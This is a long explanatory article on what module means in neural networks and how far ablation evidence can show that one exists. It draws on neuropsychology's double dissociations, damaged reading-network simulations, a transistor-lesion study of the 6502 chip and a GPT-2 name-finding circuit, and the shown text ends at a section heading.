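# Modules in neural networks: finding, verifying and controlling them, and what ablation can prove

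## What a module is, and what removing a part can show

A module in a neural network is a part that carries out one function largely independently of the rest of the network. The idea comes from engineering, where a designer splits a hard problem into easier ones and builds a subsystem for each, which colleagues can analyse, debug and recombine separately. In a neural network, no programmer decides which part will do arithmetic and which will handle grammar. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and researchers then have to find out what organisation, if any, the result has. This matters in practice because a developer could inspect or remove a part that held a dangerous skill, but a skill spread over the whole network would be hard to remove without damaging much else.

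Most of the evidence comes from ablation, which means disabling some components of a trained network and measuring which abilities suffer. Older papers call it lesioning. Neurologists have long reasoned the same way from patients with brain injuries, and psychologists have argued for decades about how much such reasoning can establish. Much of that argument also applies to networks.

The smallest part considered here is the neuron, or unit, a single number that the network computes from a weighted sum of its inputs. Training adjusts the weights. Neurons are arranged in layers, and a neuron's value on a particular input is its activation. Most language models today are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which are banks of thousands of neurons that work on one position at a time. Each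 of these components reads from a shared channel, the residual stream, and adds its output back, so any component can influence every later one (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). A training run trains a network once from one random start, or seed. Another seed gives a network with the same design and data but different weights.

### From selective harm to encapsulation

Researchers have no agreed definition of a module. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) call defining and quantifying modularity an open problem. Researchers use the term in at least five senses, some much stricter than others.

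The least demanding criterion is selective harm, where removing a part impairs one function but not the others. Philosophers of psychology call this functional dissociability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains as damage to one system with little or no effect on others. Li and Subramani tested both parts of this definition in five language models of two to four billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition and school science questions. For each task, they identified the important heads and MLP blocks with an automated scoring method and set them to zero. Losing any large piece of a network does some harm, so they compared the result with that of removing a random set of the same size and make-up. On most tasks, removing the chosen components did more damage than removing the random set.

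The same components failed the other half of the test. Li and Subramani calculated a specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when its own components are removed, minus the average loss when another task's components are removed. For heads and MLP blocks, the gap was 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with another. Nearly every other task also needed the components that addition needed. For sets of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 and 26.8 points. Whether a network has modules even in this weak sense can therefore depend on how finely a researcher divides it.

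A part is sufficient for a function if the function survives when a researcher keeps the part and disables the rest. A sufficient part is not always necessary. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to languages with little training data, provides an example. A Llama model with three billion parameters kept about 70% of its normal accuracy when all attention heads outside a chosen set were set to zero, but lost less than 6% when only the chosen heads were set to zero. According to the paper, a part kept alone can score well because the network has spare copies of the function, or because the test also disables heads that were interfering.

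A third sense concerns how strongly a part interacts with the others. Its best-known statement is in Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which describes nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact weakly but not negligibly. Simon took the analysis and the following example from a 1961 article he wrote with Albert Ando. A building has perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room even out after a few hours while the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is at one temperature. In a matrix of the heat flow rates between pairs of cubicles, all the large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every entry outside the blocks is below some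 small number ε. In the short run, each subsystem of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so the room next door matters only through its average temperature.

Simon's definition allows weak interaction between parts but doesn't specify how weak, and a stricter threshold ε admits fewer systems. Lange and colleagues apply a related idea to networks, following a proposal by the engineer Hod Lipson. They measure how much the system's function depends on a given part, and how much that dependence changes with what happens elsewhere in the system. The second measure is a second derivative, ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the network's error and hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of two neurons. If the error were a sum of one term for part P and another for part Q, every such derivative between a neuron in P and a neuron in Q would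 be zero. The nearest equivalent with ablation is to remove P and Q separately and then together, because removing only one part at a time cannot show whether the joint damage equals the sum of the separate damages.

The choice of measure also affects where the boundaries fall. Lange and colleagues grouped the neurons of small image-classifying networks twice, once by how they responded to inputs and once by how they affected outputs. The two groupings had little in common.

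A module should also be reused wherever the network needs its function, rather than learned a second time, and preferably it should combine with other parts in new arrangements. Simon noted that complex systems usually contain only a few kinds of subsystem, combined in many ways, as proteins are built from twenty amino acids. Ideally, a language model would use the same part to add a column of figures and to do the addition in a word problem.

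Reuse is hard to reconcile with selective harm, because the more tasks use a part, the more of them suffer when it is removed. Li and Subramani measured what share of the components that mattered for a single example belonged to the common set for its task. Under one of their two scoring methods, the median was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks and 3.9% for neurons. The heads and MLP blocks recurred reliably but were not specific to any task, while the neurons were specific but hardly recurred. In one model, 17 components belonged to the common sets of all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that such sharing may be useful to the model, since general lookup operations could help it with new problems. Defining a module by its function instead of by a task resolves part of the conflict. Removing a part that carries digits, for example, should harm every task that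 requires carrying, and only those tasks.

The most demanding sense of "module" comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) lists nine marks of a mental module, among them speed, a restricted subject matter and characteristic patterns of breakdown. Fodor treated one mark, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated system can use only its inputs and whatever it stores itself, not what the rest of the mind knows. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently angled arrowheads look unequal even after the viewer has measured them. Few people would expect to find encapsulation in a transformer, because each component has access to whatever earlier components have written into the residual stream. A component could still learn to ignore most of that information, but this would have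 to be shown with evidence.

Psychologists have mostly moved away from Fodor's standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers, who holds that the whole mind is modular, dropped encapsulation and most of the other marks but kept dissociability. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines modules by functional specialisation alone. Two researchers can therefore agree on every observation of a mind or a network and still disagree about whether it is modular. The five senses also don't form a strict order from weaker to stronger, since the Llama heads were fairly sufficient without being very necessary.

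### Existence, verification and control

Claims about modules differ in how strong a sense of "module" they use. They also differ in whether they are about networks in general, one particular part of a network, or what a developer can do. Each of these three kinds of claim needs different evidence.

- The claim that modules exist in some class of networks needs several training runs, preferably of several designs. It also needs a control network that lacks the function, in which the same method should find no module for it.
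- The claim that a given part is a module needs its removal effects on a wide range of tasks, measured on data that played no role in finding the part, and a comparison with random parts of equal size. Sufficiency, weak interaction and reuse each need a further test.
- The claim that developers can control modules needs someone to create, move or switch off a function at a place chosen beforehand, and to show that other abilities survive. After a switch-off, an elicitation test, which is a brief fine-tuning on the missing ability, should check whether it comes straight back.

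Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the next. A network may well contain modules that current tools misidentify. When Li and Subramani applied two scoring methods to the same task in the same model, the methods selected sets of heads and MLP blocks with an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. With a single method, the sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of task, which casts doubt on any claim that a particular set of components is the addition module.

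Finding a part does not guarantee control over it either. Li and Subramani cite 2023 work by Peter Hase and colleagues, which found that knowing where a model stores a fact helps surprisingly little in deciding where to edit it.

### What to put in place of the missing part

The rest of the network uses a component's output, so an experimenter who disables the component has to replace that output with another value. The choice of value affects the result.

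Suppose a neuron's activation is 7 when a model solves 86 + 15, and its average over many problems is 5. Zero ablation replaces the 7 with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with 5. Counterfactual ablation replaces it with the neuron's activation, say 4, on a minimally different problem with another answer, such as 86 + 16. If this shifts the model's prediction from 101 towards 102, the neuron carried some of the information that distinguishes the two problems. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of problems like these.

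These operations remove different things. We can think of an activation as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, notes that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. It deliberately uses zero ablation as a harsh test, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is losing them completely.

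Replacing a component's output with zero can also cause a worse problem, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls spoofing. A replacement value deletes information that later components needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, but it can also insert false information. Later components may then process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce nonsense. For example, a neuron whose output is normally around 5 may never output 0, so if the model fails when that neuron is set to 0, the failure would reveal little about what the neuron does.

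Li and Janson measured how much spoofing matters by searching for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. Any constant, including zero, removes all the information the output carried about the input, so any extra damage from zero must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. On this task, spoofing therefore caused nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component.

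Counterfactual ablation came much closer to the best constant, and the two methods ranked the components in similar order. But it can't reveal the role of anything the two inputs have in common. A neuron that detects addition problems takes the same value for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so swapping the values changes nothing, however much the model relies on that neuron. The method also requires pairs of inputs, which are easy to devise for sums but hard to devise for an open-ended ability such as persuasion.

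### Double dissociation and three machines behind one table

A clean ablation that harms task A but not task B doesn't prove that the removed part is specific to A, because A may just be the harder task. The psychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can still read common words but no longer rare ones. This doesn't imply a separate system for rare words, because damage to a single reading system would affect the most demanding words first.

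In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for the reverse pattern as well. In a double dissociation, removing part P harms task A and spares task B, while removing part Q harms B and spares A. Two famous patients together provide an example. HM, after surgery on both temporal lobes, could repeat a string of digits normally but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, after a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material at a normal level. KF's case was very hard to reconcile with psychologists' belief that memories reach long-term storage through short-term storage. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) calls double dissociation the "gold standard" for establishing modularity in neuroscience and applies it to neural networks.

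Here is an invented example, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove part P | 40 | 2 |
| Remove part Q | 3 | 35 |

A difference in difficulty between the tasks cannot explain these results on its own. If P and Q were a larger and a smaller portion of one shared resource, removing the larger portion would do at least as much harm on both tasks. Instead, removing P does more harm on A, and removing Q does more harm on B. Still, at least three quite different systems could produce these results.

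In one machine, the one most readers will have imagined, P does A, Q does B, and the losses of 2 and 3 points come from slight leakage between two separate parts.

Another machine uses one large shared system for nearly all of both tasks. P is a tiny attachment that only A needs, perhaps a final step that formats the answer, and Q is a similar attachment for B. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) illustrates this with allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. A scientist who knew nothing of anatomy might infer that people have separate digestive systems for the two foods, when they have one system with some small chemical differences. Chater points out that even arbitrarily small attachments can produce an arbitrarily extreme dissociation.

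In a third machine, P and Q contribute equally to both tasks, and the tasks differ only in their backups. If P is removed, other components can take over its job in B but not in A. If Q is removed, they can take over in A but not in B. Chater's example is writing on a blackboard and picking fruit, which both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. Someone with an injured right hand can't write but can still pick fruit with the left. Someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. Language models may have backups like these, since some attention heads in GPT-2 compensate for others within a single pass through the network.

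The table is good evidence that P is a module in the sense of selective harm in all three machines, but poor evidence that P *performs* A. A sufficiency test would help. If an experimenter keeps P and disables everything else except the routes in and out, A should survive only in the machine with two separate parts. The small attachment would have nothing to format, and the machine with backups would lack both Q's contribution to A and its substitute. To expose the backups directly, the experimenter could look for components whose activity during B changes once P is gone, and then remove those too.

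Incomplete removal can also produce a double dissociation between tasks that share the same components. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a system in which tasks A and B both use two components, but A relies heavily on one and B on the other. Partial damage to each component can then produce a double dissociation. This matters for networks because experimenters often ablate only the highest-scoring fraction of neurons, which may be part of something larger. A double dissociation can even occur without distinct components. For example, two patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field show a double dissociation, but nobody thinks each part has its own module.

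For Davies, double dissociations still support separate modules by inference to the best explanation, like most evidence in science. That support weakens when someone produces a good rival explanation, as researchers did in the 1990s by damaging simulated reading networks. Kadlec and van Rooij go further, arguing that a stronger pattern, the reversed association, logically implies at least two processes. In that pattern, scores on the two tasks rise and fall together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. But "at least two processes" is a modest conclusion, because the common system with two small attachments would also satisfy it.

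### Why one trained network is weak evidence

Neuropsychologists often build a theory on a single patient. Davies spells out the assumption that lets them do so, called universality: all healthy people share the same basic mental architecture, so what one patient's injury reveals should hold for everyone. For neural networks, this is an open empirical question. A trained network is one sample of what training produces, and a network trained with another seed might divide the work differently or not at all. Testing the same network on ten thousand more questions would make the 40 points in the table more precise for that network, but it wouldn't show whether the next training run would give a similar result.

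There is at least indirect reason for caution. Saha and colleagues trained small networks on the same set of tasks with two different activation functions, the formula each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Ablating groups of neurons gave a clear double dissociation between two of the tasks in one network and none in the other. This shows that the tasks alone do not determine how a network is organised, though it does not measure how much seeds matter, because the design changed.

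Ablating a single network also doesn't show how well a network that never learned the function would perform, so it can't show how much of the ability remains. Suppose removing P lowers accuracy on A from 90% to 50%. If a network that never learned A would score 25% by guessing among four answers, a good deal of the ability probably survives outside P. If it would score 50% from general knowledge alone, P may account for everything the original network learned about A.

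Han and colleagues partly make such a comparison. Alongside six capable language models, they analysed GPT-2, which does no better than chance on their reasoning tasks. The larger models showed a separation between kinds of reasoning, but GPT-2 did not, so their method is less likely to be creating the pattern by itself. However, GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models and was trained on different data. A cleaner control is a model of the same design trained on the same data minus the examples that teach the function. Researchers who build modules during training have begun to make this comparison.

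## Damaged reading networks and a video-game chip

Nobody knows beforehand how a language model divides up its work, so a researcher who infers a module from an ablation can't check the inference against the model's actual organization. Researchers can make this check in artificial systems whose design is known. Two well-known test cases are a small network from the 1990s that simulates reading and the processor of an early video-game console.

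### A network that reads by way of meaning

After certain brain injuries, a person may read RIVER as "ocean". Such errors are the hallmark of deep dyslexia. People with it usually read concrete words, such as TABLE, far better than abstract words, such as JUSTICE. Patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while a very unusual patient, CAV, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. This double dissociation might suggest that the brain has separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

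In *Deep Dyslexia* (1993), Plaut and Shallice built a network that can show either deficit although it contains neither system. Plaut examined it further in "Double Dissociation Without Modularity" (1995). The network was trained on 40 four-letter words, in pairs of one concrete and one abstract word that differ by a single letter, such as TART and TACT. A direct pathway runs from the letters through 10 hidden units to 98 meaning units, each standing for a feature such as "living", "made of metal" or "has duration". The meaning units also connect to 10 clean-up units, which connect back to them. Activity circulates in this loop for several steps and pulls a rough or incomplete meaning towards one that the network has learned. A second stage with a similar layout then turns the meaning into speech sounds.

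Concrete words have 18.2 features on average and abstract words have 4.7. Plaut and Shallice based this difference on work by the psychologist Gregory Jones, who found that people find it easier to think of things to say about a word when they can picture what it stands for. The words in each pair differ by only one letter, and the concrete and abstract groups are about equally varied in sound, so the number of features is the main thing that could make the network treat the two groups differently.

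It does so through the clean-up units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the meaning units. When some 18 features are active, the total is usually strongly positive or strongly negative, which drives the clean-up unit close to 1 or 0, so it sends a clear signal back to the meaning units. When only four or five features are active, the total stays small and the clean-up unit stays near 0.5, whichever abstract word is being read. The clean-up loop can therefore repair mistakes for concrete words, while for abstract words the direct pathway has to get the features right by itself. Plaut and Shallice found half-active clean-up units in the undamaged network, as this account predicts. They had also expected the patterns for abstract words to be better organised by meaning before the clean-up loop acted on them, but found that the patterns for concrete words were better organised.

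To damage the network, they deleted between 5% and 70% of the connections at one of five places, chosen at random, and repeated each combination of place and severity 50 times. These are two of the results, as average percentages of words read correctly:

| Connections deleted | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to hidden units | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4 | 42.7 |

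Damage to the direct pathway gave a milder version of PW's deficit, and severe damage to the clean-up loop gave something like CAV's. Across all direct-pathway lesions of intermediate effect, the network read concrete words better than abstract ones by an average of 22.3 percentage points. An advantage for abstract words appeared only with much heavier damage. With a quarter of the connections into the clean-up units removed, the network read 71.4% of concrete words and 71.2% of abstract ones. A second version of the network with a different layout gave similar results.

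Every word passes through both pathways, so these figures don't show that the network has one module for concrete words and another for abstract words. Even selective harm, the weakest sense of "module", holds only loosely here, because the network also lost nearly half of its concrete words after the damage in the top row. The kinds of error could also mislead someone about the location of the damage. Lesions confined to the clean-up loop, which deals only with meaning, still made the network confuse words that look alike. A clinician who saw such errors in a patient might well look for damage to an early, visual stage of reading.

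### What happens in larger networks

Plaut's network has two pathways that an experimenter can damage separately. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether a network with a single pathway could give the same result. They trained one with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs to copy strings of eight binary digits, but to flip the last three digits for 32 exceptions among the 256 possible strings. Deleting one connection caused errors on 50.0% of the exceptions and 0.4% of the ordinary strings. Deleting another caused errors on 41.5% of the ordinary strings and none of the exceptions.

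Few patients show such a clean double dissociation, and this one came from two single connections. Bullinaria and Chater argue that a small network contains a few units and connections that strongly influence the output but perform no identifiable function on their own. They therefore did not conclude that one connection handles rules and the other exceptions. They also tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In 85 of 10,000 trials, where one would have been expected, the difference in errors between the two kinds of string was so large that a standard significance test gives it a probability below 1 in 10,000. The test probably fails because it treats errors as independent, while a single odd weight can cause many errors at once. For the same reason, significance tests on ablation results need a comparison with untrained networks.

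In a 1995 paper, Bullinaria and Chater argued that these double dissociations disappear in larger networks. Bullinaria (2005) explains why in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. An output unit adds up one contribution from each hidden unit. If three contributions are +9, −7 and +1, the total is +3. Removing the first changes the total to −6, which reverses the answer. If a hundred contributions of roughly 0.03 each give the same total, losing any one hardly matters. Bullinaria measured each contribution as a fraction of its total. On a task that combined regular and irregular items, a network with 30 hidden units had many contributions larger than their total, while one with 100 hidden units had very few. He estimates that avoiding such small-scale artefacts takes tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires.

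In a large enough network, the effect of random damage on each item depends on how well the network learned it, which favors regular items. In a simulation of reading aloud, further training on "dint" improved the network's reading of "tint", because both follow the same rule. Training on "pint" made its reading of "tint" worse, and training on "comb" had almost no effect. The weight changes from regular words add up, while those from irregular words partly cancel, so the totals for regular words end up further from the point where the answer becomes wrong.

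Bullinaria counts an output that should be 1 as correct if it is above 0.9, which requires a total of at least 2.2. In an invented example, the total is 8 for a regular word and 4 for an irregular one. In a large network, random deletion that leaves a fraction α of the connections shrinks both totals to roughly α times their old value. The irregular word fails when α drops below 2.2/4 = 0.55, and the regular word only when α drops below 2.2/8 = 0.275. No level of damage makes the regular word fail while the irregular word is still correct, so only a single dissociation is possible. Bullinaria and Chater got much the same pattern when they removed hidden units, removed connections, scaled down all the weights or added noise to them.

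This argument has two limits that matter for later work. First, it concerns random damage, whereas researchers who study language models usually select components for their effect on a task, and deliberate selection can produce a double dissociation where random damage would not. Second, failing to find a double dissociation does not show that modules are absent. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units, with one module of 100 units for long multiplication and another of 100 for long division. Removing 10 random units would miss the division module completely about 5% of the time, but removing 40 would miss it only about once in 200,000 attempts. An experimenter who damaged the network heavily and at random would therefore conclude that the two skills are inseparable.

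### Is the clean-up loop a module?

Bullinaria argues that Plaut's network fits his account, although it looks like a counterexample to the claim that large networks without modules show only single dissociations. He says that damage at each place produces a dissociation in one direction, for reasons everyone understands, and that the only disagreement is whether to call the two places "modules". He notes that Fodor's modules are innate and encapsulated, while those of the psychologist Max Coltheart don't have to be either. Calling himself a cynic, he suggests that researchers avoid the word and describe what their models do.

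Much of the dispute is about what "module" means. The clean-up loop pulls rough meanings towards known ones, and the network uses it for all 40 words. The loop is a fair candidate if a module is any part with its own function, but the network has no module *for concrete words*, which the double dissociation might be taken to reveal. The inference from damage was right that the network has two distinguishable parts but wrong about what they do.

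The variation between individual lesions is harder to dismiss as a dispute over terminology. The figures in the table are averages over 50 lesions. Malharin and Magnuson (2023) point out in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network* that in Plaut's 1995 analysis, random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. They repeated the test in a simpler design, where the input connects directly to a layer of meaning units that also connect to one another. They trained ten networks from different random starts, made ten copies of each and deleted between 10% and 80% of the connections. At every level of severity, damage to the input connections left some copies worse at abstract words and others worse at concrete words. Damage to the connections among meaning units impaired only concrete words.

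Two patients with opposite deficits could therefore have injuries to the same pathway. The network's small size may explain some of this, since Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers have only 10 units each, and by Bullinaria's standard single units could matter a lot. Averaging over many lesions removes most of that noise, so the table is better evidence about the network than any single damaged copy. Neurologists can rarely average this way, but researchers who ablate networks can, although many report results for only one set of components.

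### One resource and two crossing curves

Another way to get opposite deficits from a single system is the resource artefact. Suppose that two tasks draw on the same resource, such as a common pool of hidden units. Task A tolerates moderate damage and then collapses, while accuracy on task B falls steadily. The following numbers are invented:

| Share of the resource destroyed | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
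|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 90 | 60 |
| 80% | 5 | 20 |

A patient with 40% damage does 30 points better on task A than on task B, while a patient with 80% damage does 15 points better on B. Someone comparing the two tasks within each patient would see opposite deficits and might infer separate modules, although the patients differ only in how much of one resource they have lost.

Comparing the two patients on each task reveals the mistake. The patient with less damage scores higher on both A (90 to 5) and B (60 to 20), as expected if the patients differ only in how much of one resource they have left. Davies, following Shallice, therefore asks for a cross-over, in which one patient is better at task A and the other is better at task B. Normal performance on the preserved task is not an adequate substitute, because one resource could still explain the results even if both patients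 scored in the normal range on their better task.

Plaut and Shallice's network passes this test. The copy with direct-pathway damage read more concrete words (52.7% against 28.4%), and the copy with clean-up damage read more abstract words (42.7% against 25.4%). A single resource cannot produce this pattern, so the network must have at least two, as its wiring diagram confirms. The same problem arises in ablation studies when an experimenter compares two sets of components and removing one simply harms the network more.

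Bullinaria found that even a cross-over can mislead. Virginia Marchman's 1993 model of the English past tense had seemed to contradict him, because damage harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones. But Marchman had trained the network on irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, and frequent practice protects an item just as regularity does. Bullinaria trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. At a ratio of around 30 to 1, the two advantages nearly balanced, so light damage harmed mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections shift this balance at different rates. A suitable amount of each therefore produced a true cross-over between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones, even though the network had no separate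 parts for them.

This takes careful tuning, and Bullinaria asks whether it is unnatural. But languages come close to providing the right conditions, because rare irregular words tend to drop out of use or become regular, so those that survive tend to be common. A researcher who finds that different parts of a model handle "went" and "walked" would need to compare irregular and regular words that are equally common before attributing the difference to grammar.

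### Rare outcomes and ordinary evidence

Chance can also produce opposite deficits if a researcher tests enough damaged systems. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a network with 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses from a vocabulary of 3,226 nouns and verbs. They damaged one trained network 1,065 times, each time deleting a different random 3% of its connections. Performance on each class of word roughly followed a skewed bell curve. Most lesions did moderate harm, a few did very little, and a few were devastating.

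Scores for different word classes were only partly correlated. Some lesions largely spared irregular nouns and ruined regular verbs, and others did the opposite, even though every lesion was equally severe and the network had a single route for all words. Juola and Plunkett suggest that published case studies may likewise come from the extremes of a distribution, since journals rarely report ordinary head injuries with ordinary symptoms.

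The experiment exaggerates the problem somewhat. The network had only 26 irregular nouns to learn and got 20 right before the damage, so each word gained or lost changed its score by 5% of its original level. The most extreme scores were also asymmetric. Almost no lesions wiped out regular verbs while leaving irregular verbs nearly intact, which fits Bullinaria's argument that regular items are more resistant to damage.

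Repeating the test on the same words would not remove these chance results, because a lesion in the tail really does harm regular verbs more than irregular nouns in that network, and will do so every time. Chance explains why those particular connections had that effect, so it would be a mistake to look for a function they share. The same applies to anyone who searches thousands of possible ablations for the most selective one. Ablating the selected set should also harm performance on new examples of the same function, and its selectivity should exceed that of the best set found by an equally long search among random groupings of examples.

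Davies treats double dissociations as ordinary evidence, not as proof. He thinks their critics have attacked a position that hardly anyone held, that opposite deficits logically imply separate modules, and he has trouble finding a neuropsychologist who clearly endorsed it. He remarks that nobody writes papers with titles like "Reaction times don't mean much", although reaction times don't prove theories either.

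His examples show how strong such evidence can be against a specific theory. In the 1960s, psychologists generally believed that readers must turn print into sound before they can understand it. Patient GR could not sound out words, yet read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". These errors kept something of the word's meaning but none of its sound, so GR must have had a direct route from print to meaning. When the neuropsychologist John Marshall first heard of the case, he said it was impossible. GR's case moved opinion towards a second route, without a second patient to complete a double dissociation, because the prevailing theory ruled out what GR did. Bullinaria and Chater reach a similar conclusion about networks. They consider each double dissociation a serious challenge to a theory without modules, whose supporters must show by simulation that a system without modules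 can produce the same pattern, but they give it no more authority than other data.

The defence works best where researchers have developed the rival theories in detail. For language models, the rival to "this part performs arithmetic" is often only a vague idea that every part of the model contributes to every task, and improving on that is a modest achievement.

### Removing every transistor from a games processor

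Some uncertainty remains about how the reading networks work because they learned their weights, but engineers designed every circuit in a microprocessor and know how it works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods, including ablation, to the MOS 6502. This chip and a nearly identical version of it ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video-game console. Enthusiasts had removed the casing from a 6502, photographed the silicon under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulation based on this map is accurate enough to run the original games.

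Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and recorded whether the simulated chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. All three games still started without any one of 1,565 transistors, and none started without any one of another 1,560. Disabling any of the remaining 385, or 11%, stopped some games but not others, and in some cases stopped exactly one. A neuroscientist with the same kind of data about a brain might conclude that the disabled part was dedicated to the one behavior that was lost.

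No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. A transistor is a switch, and small groups of transistors carry out elementary operations such as adding two binary digits and passing on a carry. The games differ in which operations they need. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong ever adds two numbers whose sum carries into the highest digit. Removing a transistor that passes on this carry would stop Donkey Kong and spare the others. The transistor's function would still be unrelated to the game's content, and any other program that needed the same carry would fail too.

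The label therefore depends on which games the experimenters chose, even though the chip stays the same. If they added a fourth game that needs the carry, the Donkey Kong transistor would become a transistor for two games. If they replaced Space Invaders and Pitfall with two games that both need it, it would join the 1,560 transistors whose loss stops every game. The 1,565 apparently useless transistors may serve instructions that none of the three games used while starting up. Selective harm across a handful of tasks is thus weak evidence of what a part does, even when the measurement is perfect, the system is deterministic and the experimenter tests every component. The transistors that only Donkey Kong needs would also fail a sufficiency test, since they could not run Donkey Kong, or anything else, by themselves.

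One objection is that single transistors are the wrong unit to remove. The 6502 has modules: registers that hold numbers, an instruction decoder that translates each command into control signals, and an arithmetic logic unit that adds and subtracts. An engineer wouldn't look for them by deleting one transistor at a time. Jonas and Kording concede that removing something larger, such as the console's separate graphics chip, might roughly separate functions.

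Larger lesions alone would still not fix the experiment. Every game depends on the registers, the decoder and the arithmetic unit, so removing any of these would almost certainly stop all three games. Removing the graphics chip would too, because Jonas and Kording counted a game as stopped if no picture appeared. With games as the tasks, the true modules would look like general-purpose parts, and the selective parts would be fragments without a meaningful function. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern in language models, with attention heads and MLP blocks that many tasks share and individual neurons that look specific. The chip shows that this pattern can arise in a system with excellent modules, but it cannot show that language models have any.

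The remedy is to change the tasks as well as the unit being removed. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. An experimenter could then compare a program that only adds with one that only copies numbers between registers. Removing the adder should stop the first program but not the second. But choosing such programs requires some idea of the chip's basic operations, which the experiment was supposed to discover. Researchers face the same difficulty with a language model, because answering school science questions may be no closer to a basic operation than running Donkey Kong is.

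Another objection is that a trained network need not resemble a chip. Engineers build processors from a few simple operations that every program reuses, whereas training could give each skill its own neurons. Jonas and Kording note that in some simple animals, losing a single neuron markedly affects behaviour. So the experiment shows that a neuron's selective effects are not enough to establish that it has a matching function, but it doesn't rule one out.

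Jonas and Kording also hold that locating a function is only the start of understanding it, whatever the size of the part. They discuss a much tougher standard, which is to describe a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them precisely enough that someone could replace it with an artificial substitute. The adder meets this standard because an engineer could swap in an adder of a different design and every game would run as before. An engineer could not build a replacement for the Donkey Kong transistor from a specification written in terms of Donkey Kong.

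## Attention heads in GPT-2 that take over when others are removed

In the games processor, disabling a transistor that a game needed always stopped the game. A language model, by contrast, can lose an important part and still answer almost as well, because other parts make up for the loss within the same pass through the network. Researchers call this self-repair and first noticed it in GPT-2 small, while studying how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

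The right next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified a circuit that the model uses to find it. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce one behaviour. This one contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups with different functions.

### How GPT-2 finds the right name

The circuit has three main steps:

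1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads read from the first "John" and write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where. Another group of heads produces the same signal by a longer route.
2. At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this signal and pass it on, which makes the heads in the next step read less from "John".
3. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", read mostly from the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score as the next word.

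Two other heads, called negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The measure of performance was the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The average was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

Evidence other than removal also supports the name movers' function. Wang and colleagues calculated what each one would write if it read from a single name and nothing else. That name was among the five words it promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Their account, in which the model discards whichever name is repeated, also predicts that a second mention of Mary should cause mistakes. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred "John" 23.4% of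 the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of John.

### Removing the name movers

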